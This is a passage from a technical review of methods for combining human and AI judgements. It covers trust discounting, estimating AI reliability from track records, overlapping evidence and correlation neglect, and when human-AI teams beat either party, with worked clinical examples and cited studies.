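Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, includes a rule similar to Shafer's discounting. An opinion in subjective logic consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate that determines how to divide the uncertainty. In its original form, Jøsang's trust discounting multiplies a source's belief and disbelief by one's belief in the source and adds the remainder to uncertainty. If the clinic's belief in the AI is 0.6, this yields the same 0.594, 0.006 and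 0.4. Unlike Dempster's rule, Jøsang's original rule for merging opinions weights each opinion by the other's uncertainty. An opinion with no uncertainty therefore overrides one that has some, and the clinician's 25% would stand unchanged. The AI's output would affect the result only if she stated some uncertainty of her own.

Sources also disagree about what the reliability factor measures. *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* defines reliability as an objective property of the source. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) describes the factor as a degree of belief that the source is reliable. The objective property is trustworthiness and the degree of belief is a trust level, so a clinic that confuses the two may think it has measured something it has only assumed. The 2023 paper also discusses contextual discounting,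 a refinement in which reliability depends on which answer is true. This serves the same purpose as the separate weights for "disease" and "no disease" in the previous section.

### Estimating trust from a track record

People sometimes choose trust levels by intuition. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010), which combines reports about a possible car bomb, gives its sources reliability factors of 0.9 (very good confidence), 0.75 (good) or 0.25 (low), and describes these values as approximate. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) discusses two ways of estimating the factors. One uses confusion matrices, which require cases with known answers. The other needs no known answers and gives a source a lower factor the more it conflicts with the rest. This can identify one bad source among many, but it can't show whether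 a single clinician or a single AI is less reliable, because each conflicts with the other to the same degree.

A clinic that learns its patients' true diagnoses can check the AI's past outputs against them. Suppose the AI was right in 17 of 20 checked cases. The raw success rate of 85% would give it a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Raw rates are risky with so few cases, though, since an AI that was right in 4 cases out of 4 would get an infinite weight. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, a survey of systems that compute trust scores, list a common remedy, which is to describe trust by a Beta distribution. This is a curve that shows how plausible each possible accuracy from 0 to 1 is. If every accuracy is equally plausible at first, the expected accuracy after *r* correct outputs in *n* cases is

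(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

as if the clinic had seen one extra success and one extra failure. For 17 out of 20, this is 18/22 = 0.82, which gives a weight of 1.50. For 4 out of 4, it is 0.83 instead of certainty.

The record still leaves a lot of doubt about the AI's accuracy, since 95% of the distribution lies between 64% and 95%. This doubt does not justify lowering the AI's weight further on the next case. An AI that is equally likely to be 72% or 92% accurate has an 82% chance of being right on the next patient, just like an AI whose accuracy is known to be 82%. But when the record is short, the weight will change more as new results arrive.

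The estimated accuracy can be used to find *t*, but it is not itself the *t* of the four formulas. Suppose the AI reported 95% confidence in all 20 cases. Taken at face value, each output multiplies the odds by 19, but the record supports a factor of only 4.5. To get 4.5, the clinic needs *t* = 0.51 if it scales the log-odds, 0.71 if it treats the AI as possibly uninformative, and 0.83 if it uses Shafer's discounting. With these values, the three formulas give the same answer for any output of 95%, but not for other outputs. No fixed *t* makes averaging match them, because the effect of an average depends on what the clinician thinks. The clinic should therefore choose a formula before it settles on a percentage, and then fit *t* to the record.

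Old results may also mislead. Wu and Konstantinidis describe scores that give older evidence less weight, so that they reflect changes in behaviour. Suppose the AI was right in 11 of its first 12 cases, the vendor then updated it, and it has been right in 6 of 8 since. If each older case counts as half a case, the estimate is (1 + 5.5 + 6)/(2 + 6 + 8) = 0.78, and the weight falls to 1.27. Such averages change slowly even after a serious failure, so some systems they survey suspend a source at once after a single critical report, such as one of a security failure.

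All this assumes that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. The skin clinic has laboratory results only for removed moles, so a record built from them provides little evidence of how well the AI performs on moles that looked harmless.

### How much accuracy estimated trust costs

An estimated weight will usually be somewhat wrong. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much such errors affect the weighted vote. It assumes that the sources judge independently and that trust is unbiased, meaning that sources with a trust value of 0.7 are right 70% of the time on average, even if some do better and others worse.

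Under these assumptions, they prove that a decision maker's overall accuracy is, on average, exactly what the trust values imply. They also prove a limit on how much accuracy the decision maker loses by not knowing the true reliabilities:

loss ≤ ½ × (1 − believed accuracy) × sum over sources of δ/(1 − trust),

where δ is the furthest that a source's true reliability can be from its trust value.

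For example, suppose a clinician is known to be right 75% of the time. The clinic gives an AI a trust value of 0.80, but the AI's true accuracy is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. Because the AI has the larger weight, the clinic always follows it and is right 80% of the time on average, as it expected. If the clinic knew the AI's true accuracy, it would follow the clinician if that accuracy was 70% and the AI if it was 90%, and would be right 82.5% of the time on average. Using estimated trust therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, while the formula allows for a loss of up to 5.

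The loss is often zero because small errors in trust do not change which judge wins. If the AI's true accuracy is 85%, any trust value above 0.75 leads to the same decisions. Bai and colleagues describe accuracy as a staircase, which stays flat until an error in trust is large enough to change a vote's outcome. In their numerical examples, overestimating a source tended to do more harm than underestimating it, and they suggest that if a clinic has to err, it should underestimate. The uniform Beta prior usually underestimates a good AI, because it pulls every estimate towards 50%.

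They also recommend ignoring sources with trust below 0.5, even though the log-odds formula gives these sources a useful negative weight. A malicious source could exploit a negative weight by reporting the truth, which would then count against the right answer.

These results are reassuring about random errors in trust but not about systematic ones. For example, a clinic that takes its trust value from a vendor's tests on better cameras has a biased estimate. Bai and colleagues leave biased trust to future work. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, mostly with four imaginary sources, so it also does not show how often real trust estimates are close to unbiased.

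### Specific or well-estimated trust

A clinic could keep a separate record for each group of patients and follow the AI only for the groups where the AI is strong, just as the rule in the previous section followed it only on clear images. Bai and colleagues likewise point out that a source that is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 50% of the time in the other half is more useful than one that is right 70% of the time throughout, provided the decision maker knows which half a case belongs to.

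However, each group has fewer cases. Suppose 4 of the 20 checked patients had dark skin and the AI was right about 3 of them. The Beta estimate for this group is 4/6 = 0.67, which gives the AI a weight of 0.69. If the AI and the clinician disagree about another patient with dark skin, the clinician prevails because her weight is 1.10. But if the clinic uses the overall estimate, the AI's weight is 1.50 and the AI prevails.

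One error in four is weak evidence that the AI performs worse on dark skin. An AI that was 82% accurate on everyone would have a 55% chance of making at least one error in four cases. The estimate of 0.67 is low mainly because the prior strongly influences an estimate based on so few cases. But using the overall figure assumes that the AI performs equally well on all patients, and a clinic isn't justified in assuming this about a group that makes up a small part of the data.

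A compromise is to let the other patients count for less. The AI was right in 14 of the remaining 16 cases. If each of these counts as half a case, the estimate for dark skin is (1 + 7 + 3)/(2 + 8 + 4) = 0.79, and the weight is 1.30. How much the other patients should count depends on how much the AI's accuracy varies between groups, which the clinic can learn only by checking more cases. Once the clinic has 100 results for patients with dark skin, it hardly needs the other patients' results. If 75 of the 100 are correct, the estimate from that group alone is 0.75, and the AI and the clinician are about equally reliable for these patients.

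### Grades of trust that are not numbers

A track record applies to one version of an AI, and vendors often retrain their systems. In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) ask when trust in an original system carries over to a copy. Their definition of a copy includes the same learning algorithm trained on different data and a different algorithm trained on the same data. They define four relations between a copy and its original, none of which involves a numerical trust level.

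A copy is *justifiably* trustworthy if it gives every possible answer the same probability as the original does. It is *equally* trustworthy if this holds for the answers that matter to the user. It is *weakly* trustworthy if it gives each of those answers the same or a higher probability, and both systems treat the same set of answers as possible. It is *almost* trustworthy if it meets the probability condition for weak trustworthiness, whether or not the sets of possible answers match.

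The paper's example is software that grades hepatitis as absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme, for a user who cares about the last three grades. The table applies the definitions to one invented patient.

| Severity | Original | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 50% | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| Minor | 20% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Major | 10% | 10% | 13% | 17% |
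| Extreme | 5% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Copy A is equally but not weakly trustworthy, because it no longer treats a minor case as possible. Copy B is weakly but not equally trustworthy, because it overstates the serious grades. Copy C is only almost trustworthy. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that justifiable trust implies both equal and weak trust, and that each of these implies almost trust, but that neither equal nor weak trust implies the other. The grades of trust are therefore only partly ordered, and any rule that turned them into values of *t* would need some other basis for ranking A against B.

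The grades can still guide a clinic's weights. If a copy is weakly trustworthy for every patient, its probability of serious disease is never lower than the original's. When the copy gives a low figure, the original's would have been at least as low, so the clinic can rely on it as it relied on the original. The clinic should give a high figure less weight, because the original's might have been lower. Ceragioli and Primiero motivate weak trust with the example of a copy that overestimates serious cases only slightly, but their definition sets no upper limit, so a copy could give nearly every patient a 99% chance of serious hepatitis and still be weakly trustworthy.

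Repeated retraining can increase the overestimate with each generation, because a weakly trustworthy copy of a weakly trustworthy copy is itself weakly trustworthy. Ceragioli and Primiero also show that two systems that start out identical can go through endless generations of such copies without ever agreeing again. The main limitation for weighting is that the grades compare a copy with its original and not with the truth, so a perfect copy of a bad classifier is graded as justifiably trustworthy.

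### Test results and background knowledge

Petrolo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust using their example of the dog trainer who rejected a classifier's "wolf" label for a husky. A person has frequentist trust in a system when she has evidence, from how often it gave the right output in tests, that it performs as she expects. Bayesian trust also requires the output to be compatible with her background, the beliefs she held before using the system. Petrolo and colleagues compare this background to a prior probability. The trainer has frequentist trust in the classifier but not Bayesian trust in the "wolf" label.

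The distinction raises the question of where a weighting rule should use the trainer's knowledge of huskies. That knowledge could lower the trust level, or it could inform her own judgement, which the rule combines with the classifier's. If it does both, the rule counts it twice. In the example with the 99% output, suppose the clinician halves *t* to 0.3 because the output conflicts with her own opinion. Scaling then gives 57% instead of 84%, although she has no new information about the patient or the AI. The formula for a possibly uninformative AI already makes this kind of correction, since her disagreement lowered the chance that the AI was working, from 60% to 43%.

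Frequentist trust is therefore the better basis for the weight, and background knowledge about the patient belongs in the human judgement. Knowledge about the AI can still affect *t*. For example, a clinician who knows that the camera was out of focus has a reason to lower *t* whatever the output. Petrolo and colleagues do not offer a formula for either kind of trust and leave a formal framework to future research.

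### A system that computes trust during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that calculates trust while people work with it. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the chatbot is and one for how much the user trusts it. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the system reports over-trust and displays a warning. If trust is lower than trustworthiness by more than the threshold, it reports under-trust. The system computes the sort of trust level that a weighting rule needs, but does not use it to combine the user's answer with the chatbot's.

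The chatbot's score uses Dempster–Shafer theory. Before a prompt goes to the chatbot, an observer may record a positive or negative event and its severity, which the system converts into masses for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "unknown". The system then uses a context weight to shrink the first two masses and adds the amount removed to "unknown", as in Shafer's discounting. The weight is 0.6, but the system multiplies the masses by 0.72, which is another reason not to interpret a trust figure without its formula.

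Ding and colleagues' system merges the evidence with a rule known as PCR5 instead of Dempster's rule, which they were concerned could drown out negative findings. PCR5 returns conflicting mass to the claims that produced it, in proportion to the mass each was assigned. For the patient with the 99% and 25% opinions, Dempster's rule with no discount gives 97%, while PCR5 gives 67%. The user's score is calculated using subjective logic, mostly from whether she accepts the chatbot's answers and to a lesser extent from her ratings.

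Ding and colleagues tested the system with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks and logged 144 steps. It ran as designed, but the scores were hard to interpret. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, while the users' scores started at 0.658 on average. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust". The gap between the two scores exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. When an observer deliberately introduced a fault, the user's score stayed the same in 16 of 25 cases. The warning alone did not change the user's score on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

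Prompts that corrected the chatbot's answer looked more effective, narrowing the gap on all six over-trust steps where the observers used them. Part of this effect is built into the system, because the observer records a correction as a positive event. That raises the chatbot's score and brings it closer to the user's, even if she hasn't changed her mind.

The study did not test whether the chatbot's score matches the quality of its answers, since the score depends on observers' labels and on masses that Ding and colleagues chose by trial and did not validate. It also did not test whether anyone made better decisions. The observers chose when to intervene, often after a user's trust had already fallen, so the logs can't show what the interventions caused. Ding and colleagues note that they could use the existing logs to check whether their Dempster–Shafer calculation responds to conflicting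 evidence better than a plain weighted sum, but they have not yet done so.

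## When the human and the AI share evidence

Adding log-odds gives the right answer only if the two judgements are conditionally independent, which they usually aren't when a clinician and an AI have seen the same test results. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by 4. The clinician knows that a patient tested positive, but her examination findings divide the odds by 6, so her odds are 4/6, a probability of 40%. The AI has only the blood test and returns 80%. Their log-odds add up to −0.41 + 1.39 = 0.98, a probability of 73%. The correct probability is still 40%, because the clinician had already taken the blood test into account and adding the AI's log-odds counts it twice.

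Treating overlapping evidence as independent is known as correlation neglect. It can be very harmful when a decision depends on two sources confirming each other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A clinician and an AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. But suppose half of the clinician's false alarms come from misleading test results that also lead the AI to flag the patient. About 0.5% of healthy people are then flagged by both, and the probability of disease after two flags is only 9%.

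If the clinic knew exactly which evidence the human and the AI shared, it could subtract that evidence once to avoid counting it twice. It can't tell this if each gives only a single figure, so it can only correct for the typical amount of overlap.

### A model of overlapping evidence

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive this correction. In their model, the evidence about a case consists of many small pieces, or cues, which are conditionally independent of one another. The worker has some of the cues, the AI has some, and they may have some in common. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so each party's log-odds are the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its cues. Three numbers describe a pairing of a worker and an AI:

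- *s*_H, the strength of the human's evidence
- *s*_A, the strength of the AI's evidence
- λ, the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

Strength is proportional to the number of cues if all cues are equally informative. A party of strength *s* has log-odds that average +*s* when the disease is present and −*s* when it is absent, with a variance of 2*s* in both cases. When the party judges alone, its accuracy is Φ(√(*s*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%, and a strength of 2 gives 84%.

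The worker multiplies her own log-odds by one weight and the AI's by another, and she decides by the sign of the total. Two further numbers describe how she does this. Her awareness of overlap, *c*, runs from 0 to 1, and she acts as if the overlap were *c*λ. Her trust, *t*, multiplies the AI's evidence after she has made this correction. The weights are

human's weight = (*s*_H − *c*λ*s*_A) / (*s*_H − *c*²λ²*s*_A)

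AI's weight = *t* × *s*_H(1 − *c*λ) / (*s*_H − *c*²λ²*s*_A).

These are the weights from Bayes' rule when *c* = 1 and *t* = 1. If the worker and the AI are equally strong, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). In the earlier example, where both put the probability of disease at 80%, adding log-odds gave 94% and averaging them gave 80%. Adding is right if there is no overlap and averaging is right if the overlap is complete. With partial overlap, a clinic should use a result between the two, such as 86% for an overlap of 0.5.

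When the strengths differ, the right weights can be very unequal. Suppose the worker's strength is 1. If the AI has a strength of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.9, the worker should get a weight of 0.92 and the AI 0.17, because she has most of the AI's evidence. If the AI has a strength of 1.8 and an overlap of 0.5, the worker should get 0.18 and the AI 0.91, because the AI has 90% of her evidence. Unlike in the weighted-majority theorem, a judge's weight therefore depends on the partner as well as the judge's own accuracy.

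Shared evidence affects how a clinic should estimate its weights. Separate track records for the clinician and the AI show how accurate each is but not how much evidence they share. A logistic regression fitted to both judgements at once, like the one Yáñez and colleagues used, accounts for the overlap automatically. To fit one, the clinic needs past cases where the clinician and the AI made their judgements separately and the true diagnosis is known.

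The trust multiplier *t* works like the scaled log-odds formula in the previous section, but Kong and colleagues assume that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. A worker who considers the AI weak should therefore expect extreme probabilities less often, but she has no reason to discount one when it appears. If her trust is below 1, she treats the AI's probabilities as too extreme although they aren't.

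Overlap reduces the benefit of combining judgements even when the weighting is ideal. If the worker and the AI both have a strength of 1, the worker alone is 76% accurate. Ideal weighting raises this to 84% with no overlap, 79% with an overlap of 0.5, and 77% with an overlap of 0.9.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the human. Suppose a worker knows 40 of the 100 cues relevant to a diagnosis. An AI that knows 30 of the cues at random would share 12 with her on average, and one that knows 60 would share 24, so the expected overlap is 40% of the AI's cues in both cases. Amin and colleagues make the same argument and add that overlap can change if the AI gains access to new kinds of information, such as data from a new sensor, or if people change what they look at.

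### Who decides best when the worker ignores overlap

A worker with no awareness of overlap gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of *t*. When the disease is present, her total averages *s*_H + *ts*_A, and its variance is

2(*s*_H + *t*²*s*_A + 2*t*λ*s*_A).

The last term comes from the shared cues. When these are misleading, they push both log-odds the wrong way, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out. The team's accuracy is Φ(average / standard deviation). Comparing it with the accuracy of the worker alone and of the AI alone gives two thresholds.

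The AI makes the worker less accurate if

*s*_A < *s*_H × (*t* + 2λ − 2)/*t*.

The AI alone is more accurate than the team if

*s*_A > *s*_H × [2*t* − 1 + √((2*t* − 1)² + 8*t*λ)] / (4*t*λ).

Kong and colleagues call the region below the first threshold *impairment*, the region between the two thresholds *complementarity*, and the region above the second *automation*. Impairment is possible only if the overlap exceeds 1 − *t*/2. When trust and human strength are both 1, the thresholds simplify to 2λ − 1 and (1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ). The table shows them for several overlaps, with the accuracy of an AI at each threshold in brackets. The worker's own accuracy is 76%.

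| Overlap | AI harms the worker below | AI alone beats the team above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | 2.73 (88%) |
| 0.5 | never | 1.62 (82%) |
| 0.75 | 0.50 (69%) | 1.22 (78%) |
| 0.9 | 0.80 (74%) | 1.07 (77%) |
| 1 | 1.00 (76%) | 1.00 (76%) |

At an overlap of 0.9, an AI weaker than 0.8 makes the worker's judgements worse, because it brings little new evidence and leads her to count much of her own twice. At an overlap of 0.5, an AI stronger than 1.62 does better alone than the team does, because it already has most of her evidence and she adds that evidence again at full weight. As overlap rises, the range of AI strengths in which the team does best shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

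The regions show who is most accurate but not by how much, and the differences can be small. At an overlap of 0.9, the most harmful AI has a strength of about 0.29 and lowers the worker's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.1%. At an overlap of 0.5, an AI of strength 1.8 is right 82.9% of the time alone, compared with 82.2% for the team.

If the worker and the AI are equally strong, double-counting doesn't reduce accuracy, because correcting for it would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave the sign of the total unchanged. But the worker is still overconfident. In the example where both put the probability at 80%, she would arrive at 94% instead of 86%, which would matter if the clinic treated only patients with a probability above 90%.

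A worker who weights the evidence correctly is never less accurate than either party alone, and she is more accurate than both unless one party has all of the other's evidence. In this model, any harm from an informative AI therefore comes from how the worker uses it. Because the table assumes an even prior, it somewhat overstates how well teams do. Kong and colleagues prove that if an AI makes a worker who is unaware of overlap less accurate under an even prior, it can't make her more accurate under an uneven one. Similarly, if an AI is more accurate than the team under an even prior, the team can't be more accurate than the AI under an uneven one.

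### Why distrust can protect accuracy

Lowering trust reduces the damage from double-counting. At an overlap of 0.9, the AI needs a strength of at least 0.8 to avoid harming a worker whose trust is 1, but only 0.6 if her trust is 0.5. An AI of strength 0.7 would therefore harm the first worker and help the second. But lowering trust also wastes some of a strong AI's evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes the team at a strength of 1.41 when trust is 0.5, compared with 1.62 when trust is 1.

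The best trust level for a worker who ignores overlap follows from the Bayesian weights. With an even prior and equal costs of errors, only the ratio of the two weights affects her decision. She therefore makes the ideal decision in every case if

*t* = *s*_H(1 − λ) / (*s*_H − λ*s*_A).

If the human's strength is 1, the right trust is 0.27 for an AI of strength 0.7 with an overlap of 0.9, and 2 for an AI of strength 1.5 with an overlap of 0.5. Full weight, a trust of 1, is right only if there is no overlap or the two are equally strong. A trust of 2 makes up for the excessive weight that the human gives her own evidence, so it isn't overtrust.

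This kind of trust level is a poor measure of the AI's trustworthiness. If the AI starts using scans that the worker hasn't seen, their evidence overlaps less and *t* may have to rise, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same. Adjusting *t* also corrects only the decision, and the worker's stated probability can still be too extreme because her own evidence keeps a weight of 1.

Reducing the overlap is a better remedy where possible. For a given AI strength, a worker who ignores overlap always becomes less accurate as overlap rises, so Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. They also suggest withholding the output of an AI in the impairment region. A clinic could reduce overlap by giving the clinician and the AI different tests to interpret.

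### Evidence from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a public dataset by Serina Chang and colleagues. Crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They also rated their confidence in their first answer. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, leaving 2,199 paired observations from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy was 61.2% alone and 82.4% with an AI.

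The results differed between the two AIs. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a simulated rule, described below.

| AI | AI alone | Worker with AI | Simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers who used it, while the difference between Llama alone and the workers who used it was too small to distinguish from chance. The two AIs helped workers by different amounts, which Kong and colleagues attribute mostly to the AIs' capabilities because they found no sign that workers responded to the two differently.

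Estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence between a quarter and a third of its Bayesian weight. They could still often follow the AI when its evidence was strong. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on a question by how often it was right in up to 50 attempts, and capped this rate at 99.5%, which corresponds to log-odds of 5.3. At this cap, multiplying by 0.285 leaves 1.5, which still outweighs the log-odds of 1.3 for a worker who called herself very confident. Workers chose GPT-4o's answer in 70% of the cases where it disagreed with their own.

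The low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that workers distrusted the AI. They saw one of its responses, not its success rate over 50 attempts, so they couldn't know how strong its evidence was. Kong and colleagues also found that the estimate varied between 0.22 and 0.37 depending on the cap, always well below 1. A later section discusses other evidence that people underweight AI advice.

The data provide much less information about overlap and awareness. One method of estimation gives an awareness of 0.32 and overlaps of 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. Another gives an awareness of 1 and overlaps of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so Llama has the larger overlap instead. Kong and colleagues prefer the second method for overlap because it measures how the human's and the AI's evidence vary together, instead of inferring this from workers' decisions. By this measure, overlap was about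 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

ChatBench is a poor test of whether double-counting harms people, because with a trust of 0.285 the model predicts harm only at overlaps above 0.86, far higher than any of these estimates. The data don't confirm the automation threshold either. With the directly measured overlaps and the study's estimates of trust and strength, the formula for workers who ignore overlap gives a threshold of about 0.8 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama. The AIs' estimated strengths, 2.02 and 1.64, are well above these thresholds, so both should have clearly beaten their teams, but only GPT-4o did. Kong and colleagues instead assign the AIs to regions by comparing observed accuracies. They caution that the accuracy formula doesn't fit the data exactly, partly because the questions had four possible answers and the model allows only two.

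To find out what better-calibrated trust could achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases in which the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule chose the answer more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only two coarse figures. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The rule wouldn't work on new questions, because calculating the AI's success rate requires the correct answers.

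Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Crowdworkers answering exam questions may also use AI very differently from doctors. Each worker used only one of the AIs, so the comparison depends on the two randomly assigned groups being alike. The estimate of 0.285 describes these workers and models, and may not apply to a hospital's staff.

### Estimates are more sensitive than decisions

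Overlap does more damage when the worker has to estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, than when she chooses between two answers. Amin and colleagues, the same six researchers as in the ChatBench analysis, study this case with squared error as the loss. They divide the effect of an AI into two parts:

improvement over the human alone = value of the AI's additional information − cost of misusing it.

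The effect of an AI's advice on a human's decisions has two parts. The first is how much an ideal decision maker would gain from adding the AI's information to the human's. The second is how far the human's actual decisions fall short of the ideal ones. The AI harms the human when this shortfall exceeds the gain, and a better AI can increase both.

In this model, strength is precision, the inverse of a signal's variance. The prior also has a precision, *s*₀, which is higher when the quantity varies little between cases. If the worker ignores overlap and gives the AI full trust, the AI helps her whenever overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if

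*s*_A > (*s*₀ + *s*_H)(2λ − 1).

The team can't beat both parties if overlap exceeds ½ + *s*_H/(2(*s*₀ + *s*_H)), which is 0.75 when the worker's precision equals the prior's. With those equal precisions, no AI would make the team the best option at an overlap of 0.9. In the yes-or-no model, the team was still the best option at that overlap in a narrow range between 0.8 and 1.07.

The results differ because an exaggerated estimate increases squared error, but an exaggerated probability does no harm if it stays on the right side of the decision threshold. When the worker, the AI and the prior all have a precision of 1 and the overlap is 0.9, using the AI raises the worker's expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.53. In the yes-or-no model with two equally strong parties, double-counting did not make decisions worse. A clinic that passes on probabilities for others to act on should therefore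 correct for overlap even if the correction would not change its own yes-or-no decisions.

### Correlated errors and an AI of unknown quality

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) modelled the correlation between human and machine judgements and described how shared errors limit what a team can gain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, credit that paper with showing that complementarity requires a low error correlation. They also claim that this correlation has an exact limit, above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better party. For two equally accurate judges, they put the limit at roughly that accuracy, so two judges who are each right 80% of the time would need an error correlation below about 0.8 to do better together than alone.

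Their derivation doesn't support this limit. For two judges with the same accuracy *p*, their formula reduces to *p*²/(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50% but 3.2 at 80%. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the formula sets no limit for judges with 80% accuracy. The proof also asserts the threshold at the decisive step instead of deriving it. In Kong and colleagues' model, two equally strong parties gain from combining their evidence at any overlap below 1, though the gain becomes tiny as overlap approaches 1.

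In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) write that Steyvers and colleagues' theoretical analysis treats the AI's quality as known. Byun and Wilder instead consider a forecaster who doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth, because outcomes are slow or expensive to observe. She does know how reliable her own forecasts are, and she knows how they relate to the AI's because she can ask the AI for as many forecasts as she likes. She wants a rule that improves on her own forecast for every level of AI quality she considers possible.

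Their rule starts with her forecast and predicts from it what the AI will forecast. It then moves her forecast by a small fraction of the difference between the AI's actual forecast and this prediction. The adjustment is safe only if such differences are sure to point towards the truth on average. Byun and Wilder prove that a rule of this kind exists exactly when

highest possible error covariance < lowest possible covariance of AI and truth × share of noise in the human's forecasts.

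Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and the share of noise is the fraction of the variance in the human's forecasts that the truth doesn't explain. If 40% of the variance is noise and the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, the error covariance must be below 0.2. When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition always holds if she is sure of some minimum positive covariance between the AI and the truth. When they are positively correlated, meeting the condition takes a better AI or a worse human forecaster, which Byun and Wilder describe as a movement towards automation. If she knew the AI's quality, any new information in its forecasts would help her, because she would know which way to adjust her own.

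Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In their main results, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench correlation calls for caution because the raw human and AI forecasts had mean squared errors of 0.51 and 0.45, while answering 50% to every question would score no worse than 0.25 if these are ordinary probability forecasts. Errors can also be correlated without any shared evidence, because two forecasters who both stay close to 50% will err in the same direction on most questions.

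They also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's, such as telling it to correct for human mistakes or to reason differently. Of twelve combinations of prompt and task, only a contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative. That prompt increased the AI's own squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, making it the least accurate version on that task. But combining its forecasts with people's reduced the squared error to 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 using the standard prompt and 0.00524 for calibrated human forecasts alone.

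## When a combined decision can beat both

Some requirements for complementarity apply whatever formula a clinic uses. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, derive several of them by looking only at losses. They divide cases into regimes, which are types of case on which the human has a constant loss *h* and the AI a constant loss *a*. They assume that the combined loss in a regime depends only on these two losses and lies between them. The combined loss is then a weighted average,

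combined loss = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *a*,

where *w* is the human's weight in that regime, between 0 and 1. Averaging over all regimes gives

overall combined loss = AI's overall loss + average of *w* × (*h* − *a*).

If the AI is better overall, the combination beats both only when the last term is negative. For that, the human must do better than the AI in at least one regime, and the rule must give her a high weight there and a low weight elsewhere. If the weight is constant, the last term is *w* times the difference between the overall losses, which is never negative. The term also can't be negative if each party's loss is the same in every regime, even if the weights vary.

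Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. The patients divide evenly into two regimes. Each cell below gives the figures for the first and second regime.

| Scenario | Doctors' loss | AI's loss | Doctors' weight | Overall combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
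| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In scenario 1, the weights favour the wrong party in both regimes, and the combination does worse than the doctors alone. Scenario 2 corrects the weights, but the AI alone is still better than the combination. Scenario 3 keeps the corrected weights and makes the losses more variable, and the combination beats both the doctors and the AI.

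Donahue and colleagues also give a threshold for how variable the losses must be in two regimes. It uses absolute values, so it does not depend on which party gets more weight, and scenario 1 meets it (0.40 against a threshold of 0.31) despite having the worst result in the table. Their general condition avoids this problem by requiring the human's weight to covary strongly enough with how badly the AI is doing relative to her.

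A combined decision can beat both parties even when they find the same cases difficult. If the doctors' losses in the two regimes are 1.48 and 0.02 and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse in the first regime. With the weights from scenario 3, the combined loss is again 0.45.

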